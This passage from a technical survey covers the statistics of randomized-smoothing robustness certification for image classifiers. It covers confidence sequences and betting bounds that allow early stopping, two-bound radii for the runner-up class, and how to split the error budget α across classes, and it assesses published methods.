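If the user draws W before sampling and publishes it, nobody can try several values and keep the best, and two people with the same votes get the same radius. The failure probability is still α, but only on average over the possible values of W. Once W is known, the rule is deterministic, and its failure rate can reach 0.002 at W = 0.5 (the mid-p bound) and 0.01 at W = 0.1. The user must therefore draw W at random rather than choose it, since 1 is the only constant that is safe for every p.

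Using one W for a whole test set also makes errors occur together. One time in a thousand, every unanimous image would receive an infinite radius. Drawing W separately for each image avoids this.

Both the user and the reader have to trust the source of the random draws. Kabaila suggests a public website that issues random numbers and permanently lists who requested each one and for which project. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements* proposes a central store from which users request a fixed number of draws and must then use them all. It is simpler to generate W from the same seed as the noise, which makes the whole run reproducible. The seed must still come from someone else, because a user who expects a unanimous count could search, without running the network, for a seed that gives a small W.

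The votes can also supply the randomness. Given the count, every order of the votes is equally likely, so the order can determine W, as Korn proposed in 1987. Two people with the same record of votes then get the same bound, provided they agree on how to rank the orders. Thulin objects that reading the record backwards can change the bound. Korn's method also does not raise the maximum radius of 3.81σ, which requires a unanimous vote. A single dissenting vote can appear in any of 100,000 positions, but a unanimous record has only one possible order, so W is always 1.

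## What does it cost to check the counts while sampling?

CERTIFY draws 100,000 noisy copies of every input, including inputs whose answer is clear after a few dozen. Voráček points out that this can give much more certainty than the user asked for. If a class has true probability 0.5 and the user only wants to know whether it is above 0.4, 1,000 samples already reduce the chance of wrongly concluding that it is below 0.4 to about two in a billion.

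Stopping early would save most of the computing time, but none of the bounds described so far allows the user to watch the count and certify as soon as it looks good. Confidence sequences do allow this, but they give a looser lower bound for any given number of samples. The time saved usually far outweighs the looser bound when deciding whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, but usually not when finding the largest radius an input supports.

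### Why stopping on a good count breaks the guarantee

The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved covers one bound, computed once, from a number of samples chosen beforehand. Suppose the user wants a radius that requires p_A to be above 0.6, and the true value is just below 0.6, so that any certificate would be false. The chance of issuing one depends on how often the user looks (the last two figures are normal approximations):

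| When the user computes the Clopper–Pearson bound | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|
| once, after 100,000 samples | 0.1% |
| after every 10,000 samples, up to 100,000 | about 0.5% |
| after every sample from the 10,000th to the 100,000th | about 1.3% |

Continuing beyond 100,000 makes things worse, by about one percentage point for each tenfold increase in the sample size. A user with unlimited patience would eventually certify with certainty. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running average strays from its true value. However long the sampling continues, the share of votes will again and again exceed p by almost

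√(2p(1 − p) ln ln t / t)

where t is the number of samples so far. The margin of a fixed-n bound is about 3.09√(p(1 − p)/t). Since ln ln t grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the share of votes must at some point exceed p by more than that margin.

Stopping early to abstain doesn't raise the false-certificate rate, because abstaining never produces a false certificate. A user who gives up on hopeless inputs after 1,000 samples, and certifies the others only from the full 100,000, still has a false-certificate rate of at most α. Checking the counts early can push the rate above α only if it gives the user extra opportunities to certify.

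The mistake still appears in current work. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict certified radii without sampling and compared it with several sampling methods. One of these draws up to 10,000 samples in batches of 1,000 and stops when a normal approximation predicts that the radius is within 1% of its final value. It then reports an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, as if the number of samples had been fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10 it used 7,281 samples on average. At moderate p_A, a run that by chance gets unusually many votes for the guessed class has a larger radius. The predicted gap to the final value is then a smaller share of the radius, so the run tends to stop sooner, with fewer further samples to bring the vote share back toward p_A.

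### What a confidence sequence promises

A confidence sequence gives a lower bound L_t after every sample t, and all of these bounds are correct together with chance at least 1 − α:

P(L_t ≤ p for every t) ≥ 1 − α

A fixed-n bound satisfies the weaker condition P(L_n ≤ p) ≥ 1 − α for one n at a time. The stronger condition requires all the bounds to hold together with probability at least 1 − α. This lets the user stop at any time and for any reason, including that the latest bound is high enough, or continue after a disappointing result. The user can also keep the highest bound so far, so the certified radius never shrinks as sampling continues.

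The same property is useful wherever samples are expensive. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) applies it to robot testing, where every sample is a physical trial.

### Fixed stages with α split equally

The simplest construction allows only a few checks of the counts and divides α among them. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2021) uses it to decide whether an input is robust at a radius r the user chose beforehand. The procedure first guesses the top class as CERTIFY does, then goes through s stages with increasing sample sizes.

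1. Draw a fresh sample of the stage's size and count the votes for the guessed class.
2. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound with failure probability α/s. If the resulting radius is at least r, certify and stop.
3. Compute an upper bound on the same probability. If even this would give a radius below r, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last.

Each lower bound has at most an α/s chance of being too high, so by a union bound (Bonferroni correction), the chance that any of the s bounds is too high is at most α. The upper bounds have a separate allowed error probability, β, because a mistake there only causes the procedure to abstain on an input it could have certified.

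Horváth and colleagues recommend four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. The last is larger than 100,000 because each of the s stages is allowed a failure probability of only α/s. When all n votes agree, the bound is (α/s)^(1/n), so matching the ceiling of a single n-sample test at α takes n(1 + ln s / ln(1/α)) samples, or about 120,000 for n = 100,000 and s = 4. The earlier stages have lower ceilings, at 1.41σ, 2.40σ and 3.15σ. A radius of 1σ can be certified after the first 100 votes if at most four are for other classes, but a radius of 3σ can't be certified before the third stage.

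In tests on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the procedure used about a twentieth of CERTIFY's samples for a network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise and a target radius of 0.25. It settled 75% of inputs in the first stage. Only 3% reached the last stage, but they accounted for about four-fifths of all the samples. At a target radius of 0.75 (3σ), 10% of inputs reached the last stage, and the procedure used about a sixth of CERTIFY's samples.

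Horváth and colleagues proved that this method's certificates have the same guarantee as CERTIFY's, so Voráček's description of the method as "only a heuristics" applies at most to the choice of stage sizes. Its limitations are that it abstains on any input that the last stage cannot settle, and that it uses 11,100 samples on an input that needs 1,500.

### A union bound at doubling sample sizes

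If sampling has no last stage, the user has to divide α among infinitely many checks. Checking after every sample is wasteful because the failure probabilities α_t must sum to at most α. They therefore have to shrink slightly faster than 1/t, which makes ln(1/α_t) grow like ln t.

Voráček avoids most of this cost by computing a new bound only when the sample size has doubled. At t = 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the failure probability is

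α_k = α / (k(k + 1))

The failure probabilities α/(k(k + 1)) add up to exactly α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms after the first cancel. Between checks, the user keeps the latest bound, which remains valid and uses at least half of the samples drawn so far. After 65,536 samples, the user has made only 16 checks, and the current one has failure probability α/272. If the user had instead checked after every sample, with failure probability α/(t(t + 1)) after sample t, the current check's failure probability would be about α divided by four billion.

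Voráček pools all the votes so far at each check, whereas Horváth and colleagues draw fresh ones. The union bound still holds because it does not require the checks to be independent. Voráček uses the randomized version of Clopper–Pearson, though the ordinary one works too.

Up to a constant factor, the distance between the lower and upper bounds is then at most

√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t) / t)

compared with √(ln(1/α)/n) for an interval at a fixed n. The law of the iterated logarithm shows that no confidence sequence can shrink at a faster rate, since the running share itself keeps straying by about √(ln ln t / t). These rates describe moderate p. Near p = 1 both kinds of interval are much narrower.

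In his experiments, Voráček updated the bound each time the sample size had grown by 10%, rather than each time it doubled, with α_k = 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). More frequent updates waste fewer votes but leave a smaller share of α for each one. He found that the results were not sensitive to this choice.

### Betting against each candidate

The other main construction replaces the union bound with a gambling game. Take a candidate value p for the guessed class's probability, and imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every vote. Money staked on the guessed class pays 1/p times the stake if the vote goes to that class. Money staked against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake if the vote goes elsewhere. The gambler puts a share q̂ of the current wealth on the class and the rest against it, so each vote multiplies the wealth by

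q̂/p for a vote for the guessed class, or (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) for any other vote

If p is the true probability, the expected multiplier is p × q̂/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1 for any q̂, so the game is fair. If p is wrong, a gambler who bets well will make a lot of money.

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If a wealth can never be negative, starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single time chosen in advance, and Ville's extends it to all times at once. So the user plays the game for every candidate p between 0 and 1, and rules out a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 in the running example. The chance of ever ruling out the true p is at most α. The lower bound is the smallest candidate that hasn't been ruled out.

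The best long-run stake would be q̂ equal to the true probability. This is the Kelly criterion, which maximises the growth rate of wealth. The gambler doesn't know the true probability and has to estimate it from earlier votes. The raw share of votes won't do, because after one vote it is 0 or 1, and staking everything leads to bankruptcy at the first vote that goes the other way. Voráček uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

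q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1)

where H is the number of votes for the guessed class among the first t. Before any votes it is ½, after one vote for the class it is ¾, and after two it is ⅚.

For the candidate p = ½, the wealth starts at 1. If every vote is for the guessed class, the wealth is 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.4 after the first four votes and passes 1,000 at the 13th. Betting therefore needs 13 unanimous votes to certify any radius, compared with 10 for Clopper–Pearson with n fixed at 10.

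Playing infinitely many games is easy because the stakes don't depend on p. After t votes the wealth is

W_t(p) = Q_t / (p^H (1 − p)^(t − H))

where Q_t is the product of the shares that the gambler had staked on what actually happened. The user keeps track of Q_t once for all candidates. The logarithm of W_t(p) is a convex function of p, so the surviving candidates form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends. For a single target radius it is simpler still. The user can tabulate in advance, for every t, the smallest H that rules out the required probability, and then only has to compare the running count with the table.

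The interval's width is at most of the order of √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t). The doubling scheme has ln ln t in place of ln t, so this rate is not the best possible, but Voráček notes that more elaborate betting schemes achieve the best rate.

The stakes affect only how quickly the bound rises, never whether it is valid. Chen and Weng prove this for any rule that fixes each bet before the next sample arrives. They take advantage of it by letting simulators of the robot suggest the bets, and a bad simulator only makes the interval wider. In the same way, a user of randomized smoothing could base the opening stakes on the 100 samples that CERTIFY uses to guess the class. But confident stakes are a gamble in the ordinary sense too. The table compares the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate with a constant stake of 99.999% on the guessed class, using the final count after 100,000 votes:

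| Copies that received another class | Radius, Krichevsky–Trofimov | Radius, constant 99.999% | Radius, Clopper–Pearson at fixed n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 | 3.78 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 3.59 | 3.71 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 1.36 | 2.29 |

Betting also works for scores between 0 and 1, with a different payoff. The interval that Liang used for average scores comes from a confidence sequence of this kind.

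### The price at a unanimous count

At a unanimous count, the price of being allowed to look can be worked out exactly. The gambler's stakes were ½, ¾, ⅚ and so on, and the product of the first n of them is very close to 1/√(πn). The wealth against a candidate p is therefore 1/(√(πn) pⁿ), and setting this equal to 1/α gives the bound:

−ln L = (ln(1/α) + ½ ln(πn)) / n

Clopper–Pearson has the same formula without the second term, ½ ln(πn). In the running example, ln(1/α) is 6.9 and the second term is 6.3, so including the second term nearly doubles the allowance for error, from 6.9/n to 13.2/n, and reduces the radius from 3.81 to 3.65.

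The betting bound is as low as a Clopper–Pearson bound computed with a failure probability 560 times smaller, or from only 52,000 votes. With the betting bound, getting back to 3.81 takes about 197,000 unanimous votes.

The loss is similar at other sample sizes. The last column uses ordinary Clopper–Pearson bounds in the doubling scheme:

| Unanimous votes | Fixed n | Betting | Union bound at doublings |
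|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.29 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 4.18 | 4.06 |

Most of the gap between the last two columns comes from votes that the doubling scheme has not used yet. At 100,000 votes, its latest bound uses only the first 65,536. At that point the two methods were practically equal, with 3.55 for the union bound and 3.54 for betting. Voráček's schedule with 10% steps gives about 3.60 at 100,000 votes.

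When more copies dissent, the radius suffers less. At k = 99,000 betting gives 2.27, compared with 2.29 from Clopper–Pearson.

### How many samples it takes to decide one radius

Against this loss stands the saving from stopping early, which Voráček measured on CIFAR-10. He trained a 40-layer network with noise of σ = 1 and asked of each test image whether it was certifiably robust at a given radius. At σ = 1, the three radii he chose correspond to probabilities of 0.69, 0.89 and 0.98. He then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. These are the average numbers of samples per image:

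| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Original network, union bound | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Original network, betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained network, four stages | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained network, union bound | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained network, betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

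All of these sample sizes are a small fraction of the standard 100,000. On the original network, the betting method needed 40% to 73% fewer samples than the staged method of Horváth and colleagues. The time per image fell by a smaller percentage, from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at a radius of 0.5 and from 0.23 to 0.17 seconds at 1.25.

Retraining changed the results. At a radius of 0.5, betting needed four times as many samples as before, and at a radius of 2, its advantage over the staged method shrank from 54% to 17%. Betting and the union bound also swapped ranks at a radius of 2, though the difference was smaller than the reported variation. Both confidence sequences still beat the staged method in every column, as they did in a similar pair of experiments with uniform noise, which certifies against a different measure of distance. In those experiments, betting saved between 15% and 67%.

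Averages like these are unstable because a few difficult images can dominate them. The number of samples needed to tell p_A from a threshold q is roughly

(ln(1/α) + ½ ln(πt/2)) / kl(p_A, q)

where kl is the relative entropy from the Chernoff bound. For a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1, q is 0.691. An image with p_A = 0.95 takes about 43 votes, while one with p_A = 0.70 takes roughly 75,000. If one image out of 500 needs 500,000 votes, it alone adds 1,000 to the average. The staged method avoids such costs by abstaining after its last stage, so the comparison if anything understates the advantage of the confidence sequences on the remaining images.

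A larger target radius also sets a minimum number of votes for the easy images. To certify a radius of 2σ, the betting method needs about 460 votes even if they all agree, compared with about 300 for a fixed n. The staged method cannot certify that radius until its second stage ends, at 1,100 votes.

### Why finding the largest radius is expensive

Deciding whether to certify an image at one given radius usually takes few samples, because for most images p_A is far from the threshold and a rough estimate is enough. A user who wants the largest radius an image supports has no threshold, and so no natural point at which to stop. The bound keeps rising towards p_A, and each extra sample adds a little radius. Halving the distance to p_A takes about four times as many samples (or twice as many if the votes are nearly unanimous), and at every sample size a confidence sequence is further from p_A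 than a fixed-n bound.

Voráček also tested a task closer to this one, in which the user samples until the two-sided 99.9% interval for the probability is narrower than a chosen width. The first three columns of numbers are his averages over 500 images, with the same kind of network. The last column is the fixed sample size at which an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval would be this narrow even at p = ½, where it is widest:

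| Width | Betting | Union bound | Four-stage method | Fixed n, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199,771 | 197,628 | 768,560 | about 109,000 |
| 0.02 | 47,215 | 49,198 | 94,900 | about 27,000 |
| 0.03 | 20,918 | 21,513 | 81,080 | about 12,000 |

The confidence sequences need far fewer samples than the staged method, which overshoots when its next stage is much larger than necessary. But they need nearly twice as many as fixing n for the worst case and not checking the counts during sampling. Adapting to each image can't save many samples here, because the required sample size varies much less between images than it does in the decision task. The allowance for repeated checks adds more samples than adapting saves.

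Voráček sees no point in comparing full certified-accuracy curves in the adaptive setting, since the procedure stops once it has certified the target radius. A user who needs a few points on the curve can still get them from one confidence sequence per image. The sequence's bounds hold simultaneously, so the user can test several radii without dividing α again.

### Choosing the sample size from a pilot

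*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to certify radii with less computation. The method decides once, early on, how many samples to use for each input.

1. Draw a pilot sample of 1,000 noisy copies and compute a two-sided interval for p_A.
2. Look up, for each end of that interval, the smallest sample size at which the typical radius is at most 0.05 below the one from 100,000 samples. Take the larger of the two sizes.
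3. Draw the missing samples and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from all of them, including the pilot.

The lookup table assigns the largest sample sizes to inputs with p_A near 1, because extra samples increase the radius most for those inputs. In the decision task, by contrast, those inputs usually need the fewest samples.

On ImageNet with σ = 1, the method used about 26,000 samples per image on average and reduced the time for 500 images from 962 to 250 minutes. The largest loss of radius on any image was 0.05. Giving every image the same 26,000 samples took equally long, but some images lost 0.35 in radius, and the average certified radius was 0.917 instead of 0.958. The difference was most visible at a radius of 3.5, where certified accuracy was 13.4% with individual sample sizes and 0% with equal ones, because 26,000 samples can certify a radius of only 3.46 even when the count is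 unanimous.

The savings are real, but the method lacks CERTIFY's guarantee. The pilot votes influence the final sample size and are then counted again in the bound, so the count is no longer binomial with a fixed n. Chen and colleagues use the full α without correcting for this or for choosing the winning class from the same votes they count. As with forecasts from a pilot sample, computing the bound from fresh samples only fixes both problems and adds at most 1,000 network runs per input.

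Voráček objects to a different part of the method, the limit on the lost radius, which is only approximate because it assumes that the share of votes will equal p_A. With a confidence sequence, sampling can instead continue until the interval is short enough and then stop with a guarantee, but this requires the extra samples shown above.

### A betting interval for a fixed sample size

Betting loses some tightness at a fixed n because the bets also allow for votes after the nth, which are never drawn. A gambler who knows that the game ends after n votes can do better. *STaR-Bets* (Voráček and Orabona, 2025) uses this idea to build a confidence interval, with each bet depending on the number of rounds left and the factor by which the current wealth must still grow to reach 1/α.

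A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin at even odds, has two rounds, and needs to turn 1 into 4/3. The best plan is to stake 1/3 first. If the coin lands heads, the gambler has 4/3 and stops. If it lands tails, the gambler stakes the remaining 2/3 and ends with either 4/3 or zero. The plan succeeds with probability 3/4, which is the most a fair game allows, since the limit is the starting amount divided by the target.

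When ruling out candidate values, a test whose wealth always ends at 1/α or 0 wrongly rejects the true value with probability exactly α. If the wealth can end anywhere else, some of the permitted failure probability is unused. This happens with ordinary betting strategies because they keep betting after reaching 1/α, and may lose what they have won, and because they keep betting cautiously when only a bold bet could still reach 1/α.

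STaR-Bets tests each candidate mean m by multiplying the wealth by 1 + ℓ(X − m) for every new vote or score X. The bet is

ℓ = √(2 ln(1/(αW)) / (rounds left × v)), but never more than 1

where W is the current wealth and v is an estimate of the average squared distance between X and m. As W approaches 1/α the bet shrinks to zero. As the rounds run out it grows.

Voráček and Orabona analyzed a simpler version that plans for n rounds but doesn't adjust to the current wealth. They proved that with large samples its bound lies about s√(2 ln(1/α)/n) below the average, where s is the standard deviation of a single score. This gap has no ln n term, unlike the gap for the betting sequence. The adjusting version did better in their experiments, but they have no such theorem for it. It isn't known how much the adjustment helps in general.

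They compared the method with both versions of Clopper–Pearson on 0-or-1 data, over 1,000 repetitions. With 30 samples, it was slightly worse than the randomized version, which no valid method can beat, and they judged it arguably better than the ordinary version. With 1,000 samples, it was very close to the optimum.

STaR-Bets comes this close without an added random number because, like Korn's method, it depends on the order of the votes as well as their count. Both methods leave the ceiling at 3.81σ, so for hard votes STaR-Bets offers little beyond Clopper–Pearson. It is more useful for average scores, to which Clopper–Pearson does not directly apply.

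STaR-Bets also allows a limited form of early stopping. Ville's inequality applies to its wealth after every sample, so a user with one target radius and a budget of n samples can certify as soon as the wealth from betting against the required probability reaches 1/α. The user must still fix n in advance, because the size of every bet depends on it.

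## What changes when the runner-up class gets its own bound?

CERTIFY computes only a lower bound L on the top class's probability, p_A, and uses 1 − L as the upper bound on the runner-up's. Recent papers such as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still do the same. This keeps the statistics simple because all of α goes to one bound. But it gives a smaller radius than necessary when several classes share the remaining votes, and it certifies nothing when p_A is 1/2 or less, even if every other class is far less likely.

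Let B be the runner-up, the most probable class other than A, and p_B its probability. When the input moves a distance d, A's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and B's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). The two limits meet at

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This radius also comes from Cohen and colleagues, and it reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) when p_B = 1 − p_A. In practice the user replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound and p_B with an upper one.

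Suppose that 45% of the noisy copies receive class A, 10% receive class B, and the rest are scattered over smaller classes. CERTIFY abstains. With σ = 1, the two-bound formula gives ½(−0.126 + 1.282) = 0.58 from the raw shares, and 0.56 from Clopper–Pearson bounds on 100,000 votes with failure probability α/2 each. The table shows other cases at the same settings:

| Votes for top class | Votes for runner-up | One bound at α | Two bounds at α/2 each |
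|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10% | abstains | 0.56 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.29 | 2.41 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.290 | 2.288 |
| 100% | 0% | 3.81 | 3.79 |

The second bound helps whenever the votes against the top class are spread over several classes, even if the top class gets 99% of the votes. If the other votes all go to one class, or if there are none, the second bound doesn't help, and splitting α between the two bounds slightly reduces the certified radius.

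Voráček compared the two rules on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and σ = 1. The average certified radius was 0.50 with one bound and 0.61 with two. He also varied how α was split between the two bounds and found no significant effect. The gain from the second bound is probably smaller at low noise levels, where votes are less divided.

### Two shares of α, or one for every class?

Voráček splits α between the lower bound on p_A and the upper bound on p_B. The true runner-up is unknown, so he computes the upper bound for the class with the second most votes.

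In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues call this division invalid because the class counts depend on one another and the user looks at all of them before deciding which two matter. They instead compute an interval for each of the c classes with failure probability α/c. By the union bound, all c intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, α = 0.001 gives each interval a failure probability of one in a million.

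Splitting α into two equal shares is enough, however, if separate samples fix class A, as in CERTIFY. The true runner-up is then a fixed class, though the user doesn't know which one, so its count is binomial and its upper bound falls below p_B with probability at most α/2. The user computes the bound from the largest count among A's rivals. That count is at least as large as the true runner-up's, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound rises with the count, so the computed bound falls below p_B only if the true runner-up's bound does too. Every other rival has a probability of at most p_B, so the same bound covers them all. Adding the α/2 for class A's bound gives a total error probability of at most α, however many classes there are.

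The argument also holds when the guessed top class is wrong. The real top class is then among the rivals, so with probability at least 1 − α, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound and the procedure abstains.

The dependence between the counts doesn't matter either. The disagreement comes from requiring all the bounds to hold, when a certificate relies on only two of them. With α/2 for each of ten classes, the chance that at least one of the ten lower bounds is too high can be about 0.5%, so it would be wrong to claim with 99.9% confidence that all ten hold.

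Delattre and colleagues support their objection with a short program that computes probabilities under a multinomial distribution (the joint distribution of all the class counts). According to their appendix, this counterexample compares dividing α by the number of comparisons with leaving α undivided. It shows that several intervals, each at the full α, do not jointly hold with confidence 1 − α, which nobody disputes, but it does not show that two bounds at α/2 fail when separate samples are used to choose the top class.

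Liang also gives each class only a fraction of α when bounding the classes separately. Two shares would be enough there too, because the class being certified is the true label, which is fixed before sampling, and the largest upper bound is never below the true runner-up's upper bound. This holds even though the upper bounds for average scores do not depend on a count alone. Some of the advantage that Liang found for a single interval around the lead may therefore come from a baseline that was more cautious than necessary.

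The cost of extra shares is easiest to see at a unanimous count, where both bounds depend only on the share and the radius is Φ⁻¹(share^(1/n)):

| Failure probability per bound | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α (one bound only) | 3.20 | 3.81 |
| α/2 | 3.17 | 3.79 |
| α/4 | 3.15 | 3.77 |
| α/10 | 3.11 | 3.74 |
| α/1,000 | 2.99 | 3.64 |

In the example with 45% and 10%, using α/1,000 instead of α/2 lowers the radius by only about 0.007. So the dispute has little practical effect on inputs with divided votes, which gain the most from a second bound, but it matters more for easy inputs on ImageNet.

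### When the same votes choose the class

The proof that splits α between the two bounds fails if the user picks the top class from the same votes used to compute the bounds, because the winner's count is then not binomial. For example, if ten classes each have probability 0.1, the winner's lower bound at α/2 exceeds 0.1 in about 0.5% of runs, five times the total allowed error rate of α = 0.1%.

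In this example, the error almost never leads to a false certificate. A positive radius also requires the winner's lower bound to exceed the runner-up's upper bound, and with ten equal classes the runner-up's count is usually above average too. With two equal classes, each wins with a positive radius at most 0.05% of the time, and these two limits add up to exactly α. These examples suggest that the certificate is more reliable than the bounds behind it, but they don't prove it.

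Delattre and colleagues' basic procedure uses the same sample to choose the class and compute the bounds. It picks the class with the highest lower bound and compares that bound with the highest upper bound among the other classes. Dividing α by c keeps this valid, because all the intervals then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, whichever class is picked. Khilji and colleagues describe a similar single-sample option for the filtered classifiers discussed below. For an ordinary classifier, choosing the class with 100 separate samples reduces the certified radius less.

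### Grouping the classes

Computing each bound at level α/1,000 makes the bounds much looser, so Delattre and colleagues' class partitioning method merges unlikely classes before computing them.

1. Draw a small first sample and count the votes. The most frequent class becomes the top class, the next becomes the runner-up, and all the remaining classes form one group.
2. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, move its most frequent class out and treat that class separately. Repeat until the group has no more votes than the runner-up.
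3. Draw a fresh sample of n copies and count the votes for the top class, each separate rival and the group.
4. Divide α by the number of these counts. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each of the others, and use the largest upper bound in the radius formula.

Suppose the 100 votes of the first sample split into 70 for the top class, 12 for the runner-up, 8 for a third class and 10 scattered over other classes. All classes except the top two start in one group, which has 18 votes. That is more than the runner-up's 12, so the third class leaves the group and gets its own bound. The other classes stay grouped, with 10 votes. This makes four bounds, each of which gets α/4 instead of α/1,000. Merging classes is safe because no class in the group can be more probable than the group.

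They tested the method on 500 ImageNet images with a 50-layer network, using 100 samples for the grouping and 10,000 for the bounds. It typically ended with three to five counts and needed no extra network runs. At high noise levels, where votes are divided, giving every class its own interval beat the one-bound rule, and grouping did about as well. At low noise levels, the one-bound rule did best, and grouping came close to it. At intermediate noise levels, grouping beat both. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as expected if they come from dividing α less.

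But the method fixes both the top class and the groups with separate samples, so the argument for two shares applies to it. The user could skip the grouping and give α/2 to the top class and α/2 to the rival with the most votes. From the same votes, this always produces a radius at least as large, because the share of α is larger and the largest count for a single rival cannot exceed the largest count in step 3, where every rival is counted either alone or as part of the group. The improvement is small, about 0.02 to 0.03σ at a unanimous count with n = 10,000.

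### Dividing α after seeing the counts

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, proposed T-CERTIFY, which uses the votes to choose how to divide α. It picks the top class from separate samples, then tries giving 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of α to the lower bound and the remainder to the upper bound. It returns the largest radius from these ten divisions. The 100% division reproduces CERTIFY, so T-CERTIFY's radius is never smaller than CERTIFY's on the same votes. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, T-CERTIFY certified more images at every radius, especially at high noise levels.

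The proof that the radius is valid assumes that the division of α is chosen beforehand, so it does not cover taking the best of ten divisions. The lower bound is highest when it gets all of α, and it is then too high in at most a share α of runs. The upper bound is lowest when it gets 90% of α, and it is then too low in at most 0.9α of runs. If neither happens, all ten radii are valid, so the chance of reporting an invalid radius is at most 1.9α, or 0.0019 instead of 0.001. The actual error rate is probably lower, because with many samples the best division hardly varies from run to run. A user can keep the guarantee at α by always dividing α in half, or by choosing the division from the first 100 samples. Voráček found that the division barely matters, so there is little reason to search for the best one.

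T-CERTIFY also loses much of the benefit of a second bound. To be sure of the top class, it abstains unless the lower bound on p_A is above 1/2, so it would abstain in the example with 45% and 10%. This condition is unnecessary, because a positive two-bound radius already requires A's lower bound to exceed the upper bound on every rival.

Its upper bound is also more cautious than necessary. Clopper–Pearson would set the bound at the p for which a count no higher than the leading rival's has probability equal to the available share of α. Feng and colleagues add up the corresponding probabilities for all the rivals and set the sum equal to that share. When one rival is far ahead of the others, the additional terms are negligible. When all 999 rivals on ImageNet have no votes, the 999 terms are equal, which has the same effect as dividing the share by 999.

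### Keeping a label among the top k

Some applications, such as search, return a list of labels and need a guarantee that a particular label stays on it. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives the radius within which a label l remains among the k most probable. To remove l, an attacker has to raise k other labels above it, and these labels compete for the same probability.

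Take the k strongest rivals, and let S_t be the total probability of the weakest t of them. At a distance d, this total can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_t) + d/σ), so at least one of the t rivals has no more than a t-th of that. As long as l's own probability stays higher, l is still on the list. For each t from 1 to k, the limiting distance R_t solves

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R_t/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_t) + R_t/σ) / t

The certified radius is the largest of the R_t. R_t has no closed form for t above 1, so the software finds it by binary search. With k = 1, the equation gives the ordinary two-bound radius. Suppose a label has probability 0.30 and the three most likely other labels have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Its radius is 0.08σ for staying first and 0.38σ for staying in the top three.

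Jia and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the probabilities. One bounds only p_l and assigns all the remaining probability to the rivals. The other, their default, computes a Clopper–Pearson bound at α/c for each class. They rejected two standard methods for simultaneous multinomial intervals. Goodman's method relies on a chi-square approximation that needs an expected count of at least five in every class, but many ImageNet classes receive almost no votes. Sison and Glaz's method has a confidence level of only approximately 1 − α, which can be slightly too low for a certificate.

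With σ = 0.5, 46.6% of ImageNet test images kept the correct label in first place under every perturbation with norm below 0.5, 57.8% kept it in the top three, and 62.8% kept it in the top five.

Dividing α by c is again stricter than necessary, because the label l is an input to the procedure rather than chosen from the votes. The k most probable rivals are also fixed classes, so k + 1 shares of α are enough, one for l and one for each of these k rivals. If their upper bounds all hold, the largest upper bound among all rivals is at least the largest true rival probability, the second largest bound is at least the second largest probability, and so on down to the k-th. For the top three on ImageNet, each bound could use α/4 instead of α/1,000.

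### Recertifying a model that discards votes

The two-bound radius also makes it possible to certify classifiers that discard some of the noisy copies. *AuditVotes* (2025), a defence mainly for networks that classify nodes in a graph, counts only the base classifier's high-confidence votes. The reasoning is that confident predictions are more often correct, so dropping the others makes the remaining votes more consistent. The paper calls this a "free lunch" because it adds almost no computation.

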